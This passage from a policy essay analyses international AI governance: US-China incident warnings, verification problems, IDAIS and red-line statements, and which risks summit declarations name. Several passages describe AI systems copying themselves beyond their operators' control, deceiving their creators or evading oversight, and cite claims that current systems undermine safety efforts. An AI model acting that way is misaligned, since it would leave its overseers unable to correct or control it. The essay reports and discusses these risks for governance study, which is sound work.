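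The managerial account fits incident warnings fairly well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would both first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. A government without such rules might fail to warn its rival because it did not know about an incident. The account is less convincing for a limit on training, where a government that cheats might gain a decisive lead. Chayes and Chayes also concede that an agreement can fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

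Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement. One possible example is the START treaty, which cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. They hesitate to count it as deep because the Soviet political system that had built the arsenal no longer existed, and its past behaviour was a poor guide to what its successor would have done without the treaty.

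Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the United States and China can reach a deep agreement. According to VOA, he thinks the limited results of the two leaders' September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, deliberately limit their proposal to a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal.

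A shallow agreement can still help governments interpret a crisis. Suppose an AI agent from an American company shuts down a Chinese hospital, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents and, as a bluff, after 30% of attacks (both hypothetical figures). A warning then raises their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%, and silence lowers it to 12.5%. They can infer this from silence only because the agreement led them to expect a warning. The agreement hardly constrains Washington, which would usually want to explain an accident anyway, but it could prevent a retaliatory strike.

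This reply also has a limit, because Beijing learns nothing from a call if it thinks Washington would be just as likely to call after a deliberate attack as after an accident. A useful warning must therefore include evidence that is hard to fake, perhaps logs that show where the agent came from and what it did. Such details may also reveal how a company's systems work. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

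### What neither side can see

Even a demanding promise restrains a rival only if others can tell whether the rival is keeping it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and engineers can use the same hardware for a medical model or a cyberweapon. If other governments cannot detect a breach, they learn nothing about a government from its promise.

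Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that China says it concentrates on applications of AI, but Americans wonder whether it also has a programme to build artificial general intelligence "hidden in the mountains somewhere". An outsider can't easily prove that no such programme exists.

Dodge and Hochberg add that secrecy does not affect both sides equally. They argue that American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not, so the restrictions would bind only the United States. This is a serious objection to any promise that only domestic courts can enforce. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far in claiming that effective verification is impossible because models are proprietary. They do not examine early methods for checking chips and computing use,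 some of which do not require access to a company's models.

States have also hidden violations involving objects much larger than software. Downs and colleagues describe cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced. The United States failed to detect most Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Dodge and Hochberg similarly note that other governments knew Germany was rearming despite the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. Better monitoring of AI would not help much if governments were equally reluctant to act on what they found.

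Negotiators can respond by choosing obligations that are easier to check. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The regulators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check a ship's certificate in port and detain a ship that lacked one, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school treats this as a success for openness, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the threat of detention. Both were probably necessary, because inspection would have changed little without a penalty, and ports needed inspections to know which ships to detain.

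Secret training runs and careless protection of weights are hard to detect, like discharges at sea. A large data centre is more like a ballast tank, because inspectors can at least find it. A country harmed by an incident can partly check whether another country kept a promise to warn it. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If Australia had a warning agreement with the United States, it could compare the date of the breach with the date of the warning. This check works only for incidents that the victim discovers, so a failure of control inside a laboratory could still go unreported.

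### When governments change

Most international arrangements on AI are informal, so a new leader can abandon them without breaking the law, and elections regularly bring in leaders with different views. The argument from turnover is that a partner who foresees this will hesitate to give up anything lasting in return for a promise that the next leader may not keep.

American policy since 2023 is the main example. The Biden administration created an AI safety institute and made Executive Order 14110 the centre of its safety policy. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. His vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit the next month, and the United States did not sign the summit's statement. *Liberal Democracies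 Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the administration later renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not use the word "safety". Sullivan says that he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue with China, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

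The policy then changed again. In November 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) described the administration as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI. Six months later, the same administration was exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed officials in both capitals. The shift shows that a government may not hold one position even until the next election, but also that a new danger can bring a reluctant government back to talks.

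Commercial competition can change a government's position as thoroughly as an election can, and Kraus gives an example from France. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. The French company Mistral then raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. In late 2023, about 18 months after its proposal, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Macron was president throughout.

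A formal treaty offers only partial protection. In his first term, Trump withdrew or moved to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and the Open Skies Treaty, among others. The better reply is that some cooperation continues below the level of leaders. China Focus describes research exchanges between American and Chinese institutions that survived a political freeze when channels on climate and arms control did not, though it asks why their work so rarely reaches policymakers. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees signs that both American parties recognise the need to stay in contact with China on AI. The bureaucratic habits that Chayes and Chayes describe may also help, but they take time to form, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months.

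### What would count as evidence

The sceptical case can become impossible to refute, because sceptics can blame competition if an agreement collapses and call the agreement shallow if it lasts. To avoid this, someone has to estimate beforehand what the parties would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend up to that point. For a promise to test frontier models before release, this would mean recording which developers already run which tests. With such a baseline, the following observations would support or weaken the sceptical case.

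| Argument | Would support the sceptics | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | A government rejects a measure against a shared danger because its rival would benefit more | A government signs a measure that it expects to help its rival more |
| Depth | Companies and agencies carry on exactly as before | A developer delays a release to comply, or a warning stops a government from retaliating |
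| Verification | A state hides a serious breach for years | Monitors find a breach while the other side can still respond |
| Turnover | A new leader drops a measure although the danger and the rival's conduct have not changed | A measure survives a change of the party in power |

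## Two cases that the wrong risks are left out

Other critics object more to which risks such promises cover than to how weak the promises are. Some think that an agreement on misuse, security and fast capability gains leaves out the largest danger, loss of control. Others think that the countries that build the most capable models chose the list of risks to suit themselves.

### Why loss of control may not be able to wait

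If an AI system more capable than its operators copies itself beyond their reach, they may never get a chance to correct the mistake. By contrast, a hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, and police can arrest fraudsters. Many defences against misuse, such as identity checks and account monitoring, stop a criminal who wants a model's help but would not stop a model that works against its own developers. People who hold this view conclude that governments cannot set aside AI's long-term trajectory while they deal with easier problems.

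Preparation also takes time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states need three years to develop reliable ways of checking and slowing AI development, and that they spend two years on misuse before they start. If an uncontrollable system has a 10% chance of appearing in any given year, there is a 14% chance that the first one appears during the two years when the tools would have been ready without the delay. With a 1% annual chance, the figure is about 2%. Even 2% would be a serious added risk if the result could be human extinction, so the argument doesn't depend on the danger being close. It assumes that work on misuse would delay the other work, and that the tools would succeed.

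### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) show how much of this scientists from China and the West can state jointly. Bengio convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Its joint statement is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the next three statements, and the London statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society* (2026).

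| Dialogue | Misuse | Loss of control | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A near-term risk, because safety filters are easy to bypass | A "serious risk" from future systems | Governments should define them, and any system that crosses one must shut down, with all its copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | A ban on systems that can replicate or improve on their own, seek power or deceive their creators | The main recommendation |
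| Venice, September 2024 | Part of the Beijing red lines | Part of the Beijing red lines | Developers should show national authorities that their systems will not cross them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not a focus | The main subject, with evidence that present systems deceive | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks |
| London, April 2026 | The main subject: cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | One mention, in the closing paragraph | None; capability thresholds trigger tests and delayed release |

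The early demands were severe. At Oxford, 19 signatories wanted governments to register every model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They did not specify the red lines, but the Beijing meeting did five months later. Its signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two Chinese companies that would have had to obey. IDAIS reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not commit them to anything.

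In Venice the scientists turned to institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends emergency preparedness, a framework for safety assurance, and independent research on verification. It also suggests, in a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, that countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. The Shanghai signatories returned to the danger itself, stating that some current systems already show a "propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at the accompanying conference, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI warned that systems could escape control by improving themselves.

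The London signatories wrote mostly about human attackers. They predicted that people with very few resources would acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. They wanted tests and delays written into a legal compact, early access to new models for verified defenders, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The organisers choose a theme for each meeting, and London's was AI-enabled attacks, so this focus doesn't show a retreat from red lines. The participants had not changed much. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements, including London's, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

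A better reading is that people who greatly fear loss of control found it worthwhile to sign a text about misuse. They explained why in the closing paragraph, where they described the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning of later risks, including loss of control. But they tied the tests to deployment and release, and did not address a model that a company keeps for its own research. This gap divided Alta and Borea, and it has become more urgent as companies use AI to develop AI.

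### The call for red lines

In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The signatories include Yao, Zhang, the Chinese developer Z.ai and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eleven former heads of state and ministers have also signed, though they can no longer commit a government.

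The signatories did not endorse particular red lines, but the organisers offer examples. Some would forbid uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Others would forbid AI systems from helping to build weapons of mass destruction or copying themselves without permission. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". This is the same argument as the one for partial agreement, except that it includes loss of control among the risks on which states can agree.

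The evidence is that six workshops on red lines, held in five countries, independently produced the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is weak evidence about governments' views, because people who attend such workshops probably favour red lines already. One of the six, autonomous weapons, also falls outside the UN bodies' non-military remit.

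A clear rule is also hard to draft. One proposed rule would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A company that has told its AI agents to help build their successor could argue that it had authorised this. A government worried about runaway progress would say that the company had broken the rule, and both could defend their reading.

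The campaign's deadline was ambitious. In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* was still urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and it acknowledged that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies made a different request on 28 July 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list posted on GitHub by the user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These four American companies employ 98% of the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz's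 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that the number later rose to 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories believe that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they do not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow development alone.

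Fortune found the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatures. Employees who want to slow down now can support it, and so can those who only want the option. The signatories know the technology firsthand, so their alarm about automated research should be taken seriously. But they also work for the leading companies, which would keep their lead under a rule that slowed everybody equally.

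### What loss of control adds to an agreement

Governments have acknowledged the danger in their own texts. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on states to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from that month's conference in Shanghai, puts preventing malicious use and keeping AI under human control in the same paragraph. The scientists may have had some influence. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes that unofficial statements such as those from Oxford and Beijing informed later official talks. Still, these governments have accepted only a principle. MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, also chose its quotations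 because they were promising.

Much of what a government would do against misuse also helps against loss of control. Borea accepted testing, protection of weights and incident warnings for that reason. Less is therefore missing than the objection suggests. The main gaps are rules for models that companies use internally, a tested ability to shut systems down, and ways to slow development if that becomes necessary.

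A partial agreement can include some measures on fast capability gains even if governments don't share a forecast of AI progress. Companies could report to their governments how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and governments could fund joint work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. A government that expects progress to level off would lose little by accepting either measure, because neither limits what its companies may build.

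A halt in training is different, because it means giving up a great deal if the danger turns out to be small. Some critics think that only a halt would be enough. A partial agreement does not include one, so if they are right, it will fail to prevent the disaster they fear. The best reply is that a halt would also need verification and incident warnings, so building these first wastes no time. But that holds only if governments don't stop at the partial agreement.

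### Who chose the list

The objection about priorities is partly that many countries were absent when governments and experts drew up the list. UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, has counted 118 countries outside the main international discussions of AI governance. Most countries also have no frontier models to protect, so a standard for securing model weights mainly protects the property of American and Chinese companies.

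Security measures can disadvantage countries that had no part in writing them. The London signatories, for example, would limit the most dangerous biological AI tools to "validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions". They did not specify who would vet a laboratory in Lagos or Dhaka. If only the leading AI countries ran the vetting, a vaccine researcher elsewhere could lose access to a useful tool because nobody had vetted her institution.

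Dependence on foreign AI is already a practical problem. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 while the company complied with export controls. According to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. For a government in that position, suddenly losing access to a foreign model may be a more likely disaster than the theft of one.

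The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting in July that AI governance requires states to carry out their multilateral commitments, with financing and measurable progress. It described capacity-building in the global South as key. Governments usually use that term to mean training, infrastructure and help with regulation.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, doubt that access is enough. They criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself, which leaves out the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads. They also found that the Geneva discussions seldom covered which companies and governments were responsible for particular harms, and largely omitted warfare and domestic surveillance. Cheap access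 to a foreign company's model would not answer this criticism and could increase dependence on that company.

On misuse itself, a good reply is that a criminal can use a model to shut down a hospital in a country that has never trained one, and a country with few security specialists will take longer to recover. Cora had its own reasons to accept tests and incident warnings, even though it built no frontier models.

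### What the Geneva consultations found

The UN's consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly.

The ranking partly supports the objection. If most governments care more about capacity than about safety, a short list limited to misuse, security and fast capability gains leaves out what they want most. Capacity and infrastructure also recur in the co-chairs' summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

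But the ranking does not show that safety mainly concerns rich countries. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the people who put safety first may therefore live in countries that build no frontier models. A government and its citizens can also want different things. A ministry trying to attract data centres has reason to favour capacity, while a civil liberties group in the same country may worry about how the police will use AI.

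The figures can't settle the point, because a group's overall ranking does not show how its African or Asian members ranked the options, or how close the second option came to the first. Respondents were also self-selected. "Safety" is a broad term, so someone who ranks it first may be thinking of chatbots that harm children and have no opinion about the theft of model weights.

The United States, the country with the most computing power, made little effort to set the agenda in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta describe it as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser spoke there and emphasised adoption and economic growth. The United States was pursuing its priorities elsewhere, for example at the Pax Silica summit in June, where 34 other nations joined it in a statement supporting AI-led growth.

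### China's offer of access

China has built its AI diplomacy around governments that want more AI capacity. At the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions, Xi promoted Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the organisation as a partner that would help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", and contrast it with an exclusive club.

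The organisation's 29 signatories make up 15% of the UN's membership. Even if all of them were among the 118 countries that UNCTAD counted, three quarters of those countries would not have signed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise observed that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The low African membership is more damaging, since African governments should be among the most likely to want such an offer.

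The same participants thought that China had so far delivered capacity mainly through openly released models rather than diplomatic commitments. Some firms choose Chinese models because American ones cost too much or are harder to get. A country can download these models without joining any organisation. But the supply depends on the developers, and participants noticed that some were already moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. If the organisation obliged its members to keep models available, it would offer more secure access than downloads alone.

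Both powers are therefore competing to sell AI to foreign governments, which gives those governments some bargaining power. They could make their support for security standards conditional on training, computing time or guaranteed access.

### An agreement with room for access

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes a roadmap for the first two Dialogues that includes both a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and another for capacity and access. Combining them makes it harder for the leading AI countries to agree to the evaluations and postpone work on capacity and access.

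Some of the capacity clauses would not need a bargain. The London signatories wanted governments to build defences against biological attack, especially in regions where weak biosecurity creates "shared vulnerabilities". A pathogen released in a country without laboratories to detect it will spread to countries that have them, so a rich government has its own reason to pay for laboratories there. It has the same reason to pay for teams that respond to cyberattacks, but subsidised computing is closer to a compromise.

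The objection about priorities is therefore more a reason to change what a partial agreement covers than to reject the idea. It does rule out one version, in which the United States and China agree on a short list and then present it to other countries as the world's common ground. The two countries could still sign such a list as a bilateral agreement, provided it placed no duties on countries that had not helped to write it.

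Open models are the hardest item to include because fear of losing control and fear of dependence lead to opposite demands, as they did for Borea and Cora. The London signatories suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open models, and delaying a risky release instead of banning it. Cora would still get its models, but later and with gaps in their knowledge of biology. The scientists do not expect filtering alone to be a lasting solution, but they think it may meaningfully slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while stronger safeguards are developed.

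## What the summit and UN texts agree on

Misuse and loss of control appear in the declarations of the first two AI summits but not in those of the next two, which many more countries endorsed. The adopted texts therefore only partly support the claim, often made by supporters of partial agreement, that governments already share a list of priority risks.

The wording in the table below comes from the original texts: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) and the G7 leaders' call on the safety of minors online. The last row, on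 the Geneva co-chairs' summary, uses the extract that the UN Innovation Network published.

Countries can join a declaration after the summit, so the counts depend on the date. The first Paris list had 58 countries, but Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 two days after the summit. The New Delhi total rose from 88 countries and organisations to 91 within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

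| Text | Misuse | Security | Fast capability gains or loss of control | Endorsed by | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Potential intentional misuse", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Cybersecurity, as an area where AI may do harm | "Unintended issues of control"; a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia |
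| Seoul, May 2024 | Help for "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | Robustness against "malicious adversarial attacks" | Systems that "evade human oversight", deceive people or replicate on their own | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China, Brazil |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Nothing on control; "rapid development" as background | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China | US, UK |
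| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | "The importance of security in AI systems" | Nothing on control; AI as "an inflection point" | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Nigeria, South Africa |
| Évian growth statement, June 2026 | Not named | Cyber experts should share information and best practices | "Rapid advancement of capabilities" in frontier models | The G7, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | Brazil and India, both partners at the summit |
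| Évian call on minors, June 2026 | Child abuse images, intimate deepfakes, grooming, recruitment by extremists | Online services should be "safe-by-design, secure" | Nothing | The G7, with support from Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea | No summit partner is missing |
| Geneva summary, July 2026 | Heads none of the four areas | Heads none of the four areas | Nothing | Nobody: it is the co-chairs' own account | Does not apply |

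### Which risks governments named

Ministers were most specific in Seoul. At Bletchley, governments had mentioned misuse and "issues of control" in one sentence and said both arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. Six months later, ministers described dangers that an evaluator could test for, such as a model meaningfully helping a terrorist group to make or acquire a chemical weapon, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They also wanted to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

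The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, including those companies made in Seoul. They used the word "risks" only for dangers to the integrity of information. The New Delhi text, issued a year later, contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "misuse", "safety" or "risk".

Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul statement, 25 (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) also endorsed the New Delhi declaration 21 months later. Some of them had new leaders by then, but the host's choice of subject is a simpler explanation for the change in emphasis than governments ceasing to believe in the dangers. Britain had invited governments to discuss safety, while India organised its summit around seven themes, including skills, access, energy efficiency and economic growth. The declaration that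 28 countries signed at Bletchley also partly reflects what Britain had asked them to discuss.

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but only the Bletchley declaration mentions misuse and control. China took part in the Seoul summit but is not on the ministers' list, and the United States did not sign in Paris. Leaving aside their bilateral talks, the Bletchley declaration therefore has the strongest wording in the table that both countries have accepted. It is three years old, and the American administration that accepted it has left office.

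The texts contain less agreement on security than they seem to. Governments did not mention the theft of a model's weights in any of them, so the texts don't show agreement on protecting weights. The Seoul ministers treated resistance to attack as one criterion for judging a model, and the other summits mostly used "secure" as one of several adjectives. G7 leaders mentioned "technology leakage" at Évian, but in a passage about trade practices and supply chains.

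Nearly every text mentions rapid AI progress, mostly as a reason for holding the meeting. The Évian growth statement is a partial exception, because in it the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks with supervisors and technology companies, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing. That group had already encouraged governments to monitor and address the cyber risks of AI, in a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published eight months earlier. The new request was therefore a fairly small step beyond the group's existing work.

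### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

The Paris statement required little of its signatories, but two of the countries most involved in AI safety refused to sign it. The American government did not immediately give a reason, according to Reuters. The best guide to its reasons is Vice-President Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. Signatories also wanted AI to be "inclusive" and "sustainable for people and the planet", aims that fitted badly with the Trump administration's policies on diversity and climate.

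A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The government also complained that the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, so it would have been hard for it to address national security properly.

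Britain wanted the text to say more about security, while Vance wanted less regulation and less talk of safety. If drafters left out misuse and loss of control to make the text easier to sign, they failed to win over the United States and may have given Britain a reason not to sign.

Britain's stated reason is less convincing because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose security passage is hardly any stronger. Reluctance to sign something that Washington had rejected would better explain its conduct, though the government did not give that as a reason. The American endorsement in New Delhi is less surprising. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the text as non-binding, and its endorsers expressly recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

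### What the Geneva co-chairs observed

The four areas of "emerging convergence" in the Geneva summary are AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights and cooperation. The co-chairs made AI's promise conditional on people weighing its opportunities against its risks and on countries gaining capacity, "not access alone". On divides, they called investment and technology sharing essential, because gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Under human rights, they singled out the protection of children, and under cooperation, they described the UN as a "distinctive convening platform".

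None of the four areas is mainly about misuse or security. Misuse is arguably included in the harms to children or the unnamed risks in the first area, but a government could accept all four without having a view on cyberattacks or stolen models.

The co-chairs' summary shows which subjects the co-chairs thought they could describe as convergent without provoking a protest. Delegations did not negotiate the text, so it cannot show what they would have signed. In the UN's consultation, governments ranked capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first, and the co-chairs' choice of subjects is closer to the governments' priorities. Under the fourth area, the co-chairs also recommend the institution that organised the meeting.

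### Wide forums and narrow ones

The size of the forum may explain these differences. Perhaps large forums can agree on access, capacity and child protection, while smaller ones can also agree on misuse and security.

The best evidence of partial agreement on AI risks comes from the G7's digital ministers, who met in Paris in May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) reports that they discussed cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary of the agreement also refers to "misuse and vulnerabilities".

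The ministers' online meeting on 20 October produced much more specific wording. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the chair's statement from a provisional Japanese translation. The statement separates the misuse of frontier models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons from cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before they release a model. This comes closer than a rule about release alone to covering models that a company keeps for internal use.

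The results were still modest. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that ministers discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. They also had the option of creating a high-level group to respond to serious and rapid developments in frontier AI, but did not decide to do so. Such a group would be one of the few measures aimed directly at fast capability gains.

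France, which chaired the meeting, limited the discussion of AI security to the G7 and the OECD. For the discussion of minors, it also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. This fits the hypothesis, but France chose the guests, so nobody knows whether those five governments would have accepted the wording on misuse. Brazil and India had also supported the Évian call on minors but not the growth statement. They probably withheld support more because of trade imbalances and state subsidies, which take up most of that statement, than because of its one paragraph on AI.

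Smaller groups also went further at the first two summits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed testing with ten AI and cloud companies at Bletchley. The same ten countries and the EU later affirmed the need to coordinate safety research in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) annexed that statement to a declaration supporting efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. All ten countries had the expertise or the money to build such an institute.

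Several facts don't fit the hypothesis. The Bletchley summit included participants from every region and produced clear wording on misuse and control. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda endorsed the more detailed Seoul text. Governments in poorer countries are therefore willing to endorse a text about bioweapons and AI systems that evade oversight, at least when they are invited to.

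The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023, is another example. Its code of conduct asks developers to consider risks from weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined a group that supports the process, according to 春夏冬. Expressing support requires very little of a government, but the group is larger than the list of countries that signed in Paris.

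Narrow forums also spend time on subjects that the hypothesis assigns to wide ones, such as access to AI. Access was urgent at the G7 summit in Évian because the United States had just restricted foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models.

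A wide agreement on protecting children is also an agreement about one kind of misuse, because someone who uses AI to produce abuse images or an intimate deepfake of a classmate is deliberately using it to cause harm. G7 leaders called the prohibition of such content "a non-negotiable principle", which is firmer language than any they used about cyberattacks. An agreement on child protection does little about bioweapons, however.

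In the call on minors, the leaders wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, and the purpose was to evaluate how AI affects minors' safety. They did not agree to common tests of frontier models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) overstates the call by saying that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data and adopt such evaluations and standards.

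President Macron's account of the summit also went beyond the adopted texts. In *G7*, the transcript of his closing press conference, Macron (2026) listed nine unanimous statements, none devoted to AI alone. He then reported an agreement to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. The growth statement does not mention such a platform. Macron wanted to keep these models away from "authoritarian regimes" and people who threaten cybersecurity. If other members share his view, the G7 finds misuse easier to discuss partly because China, the government that several members suspect, does not take part.

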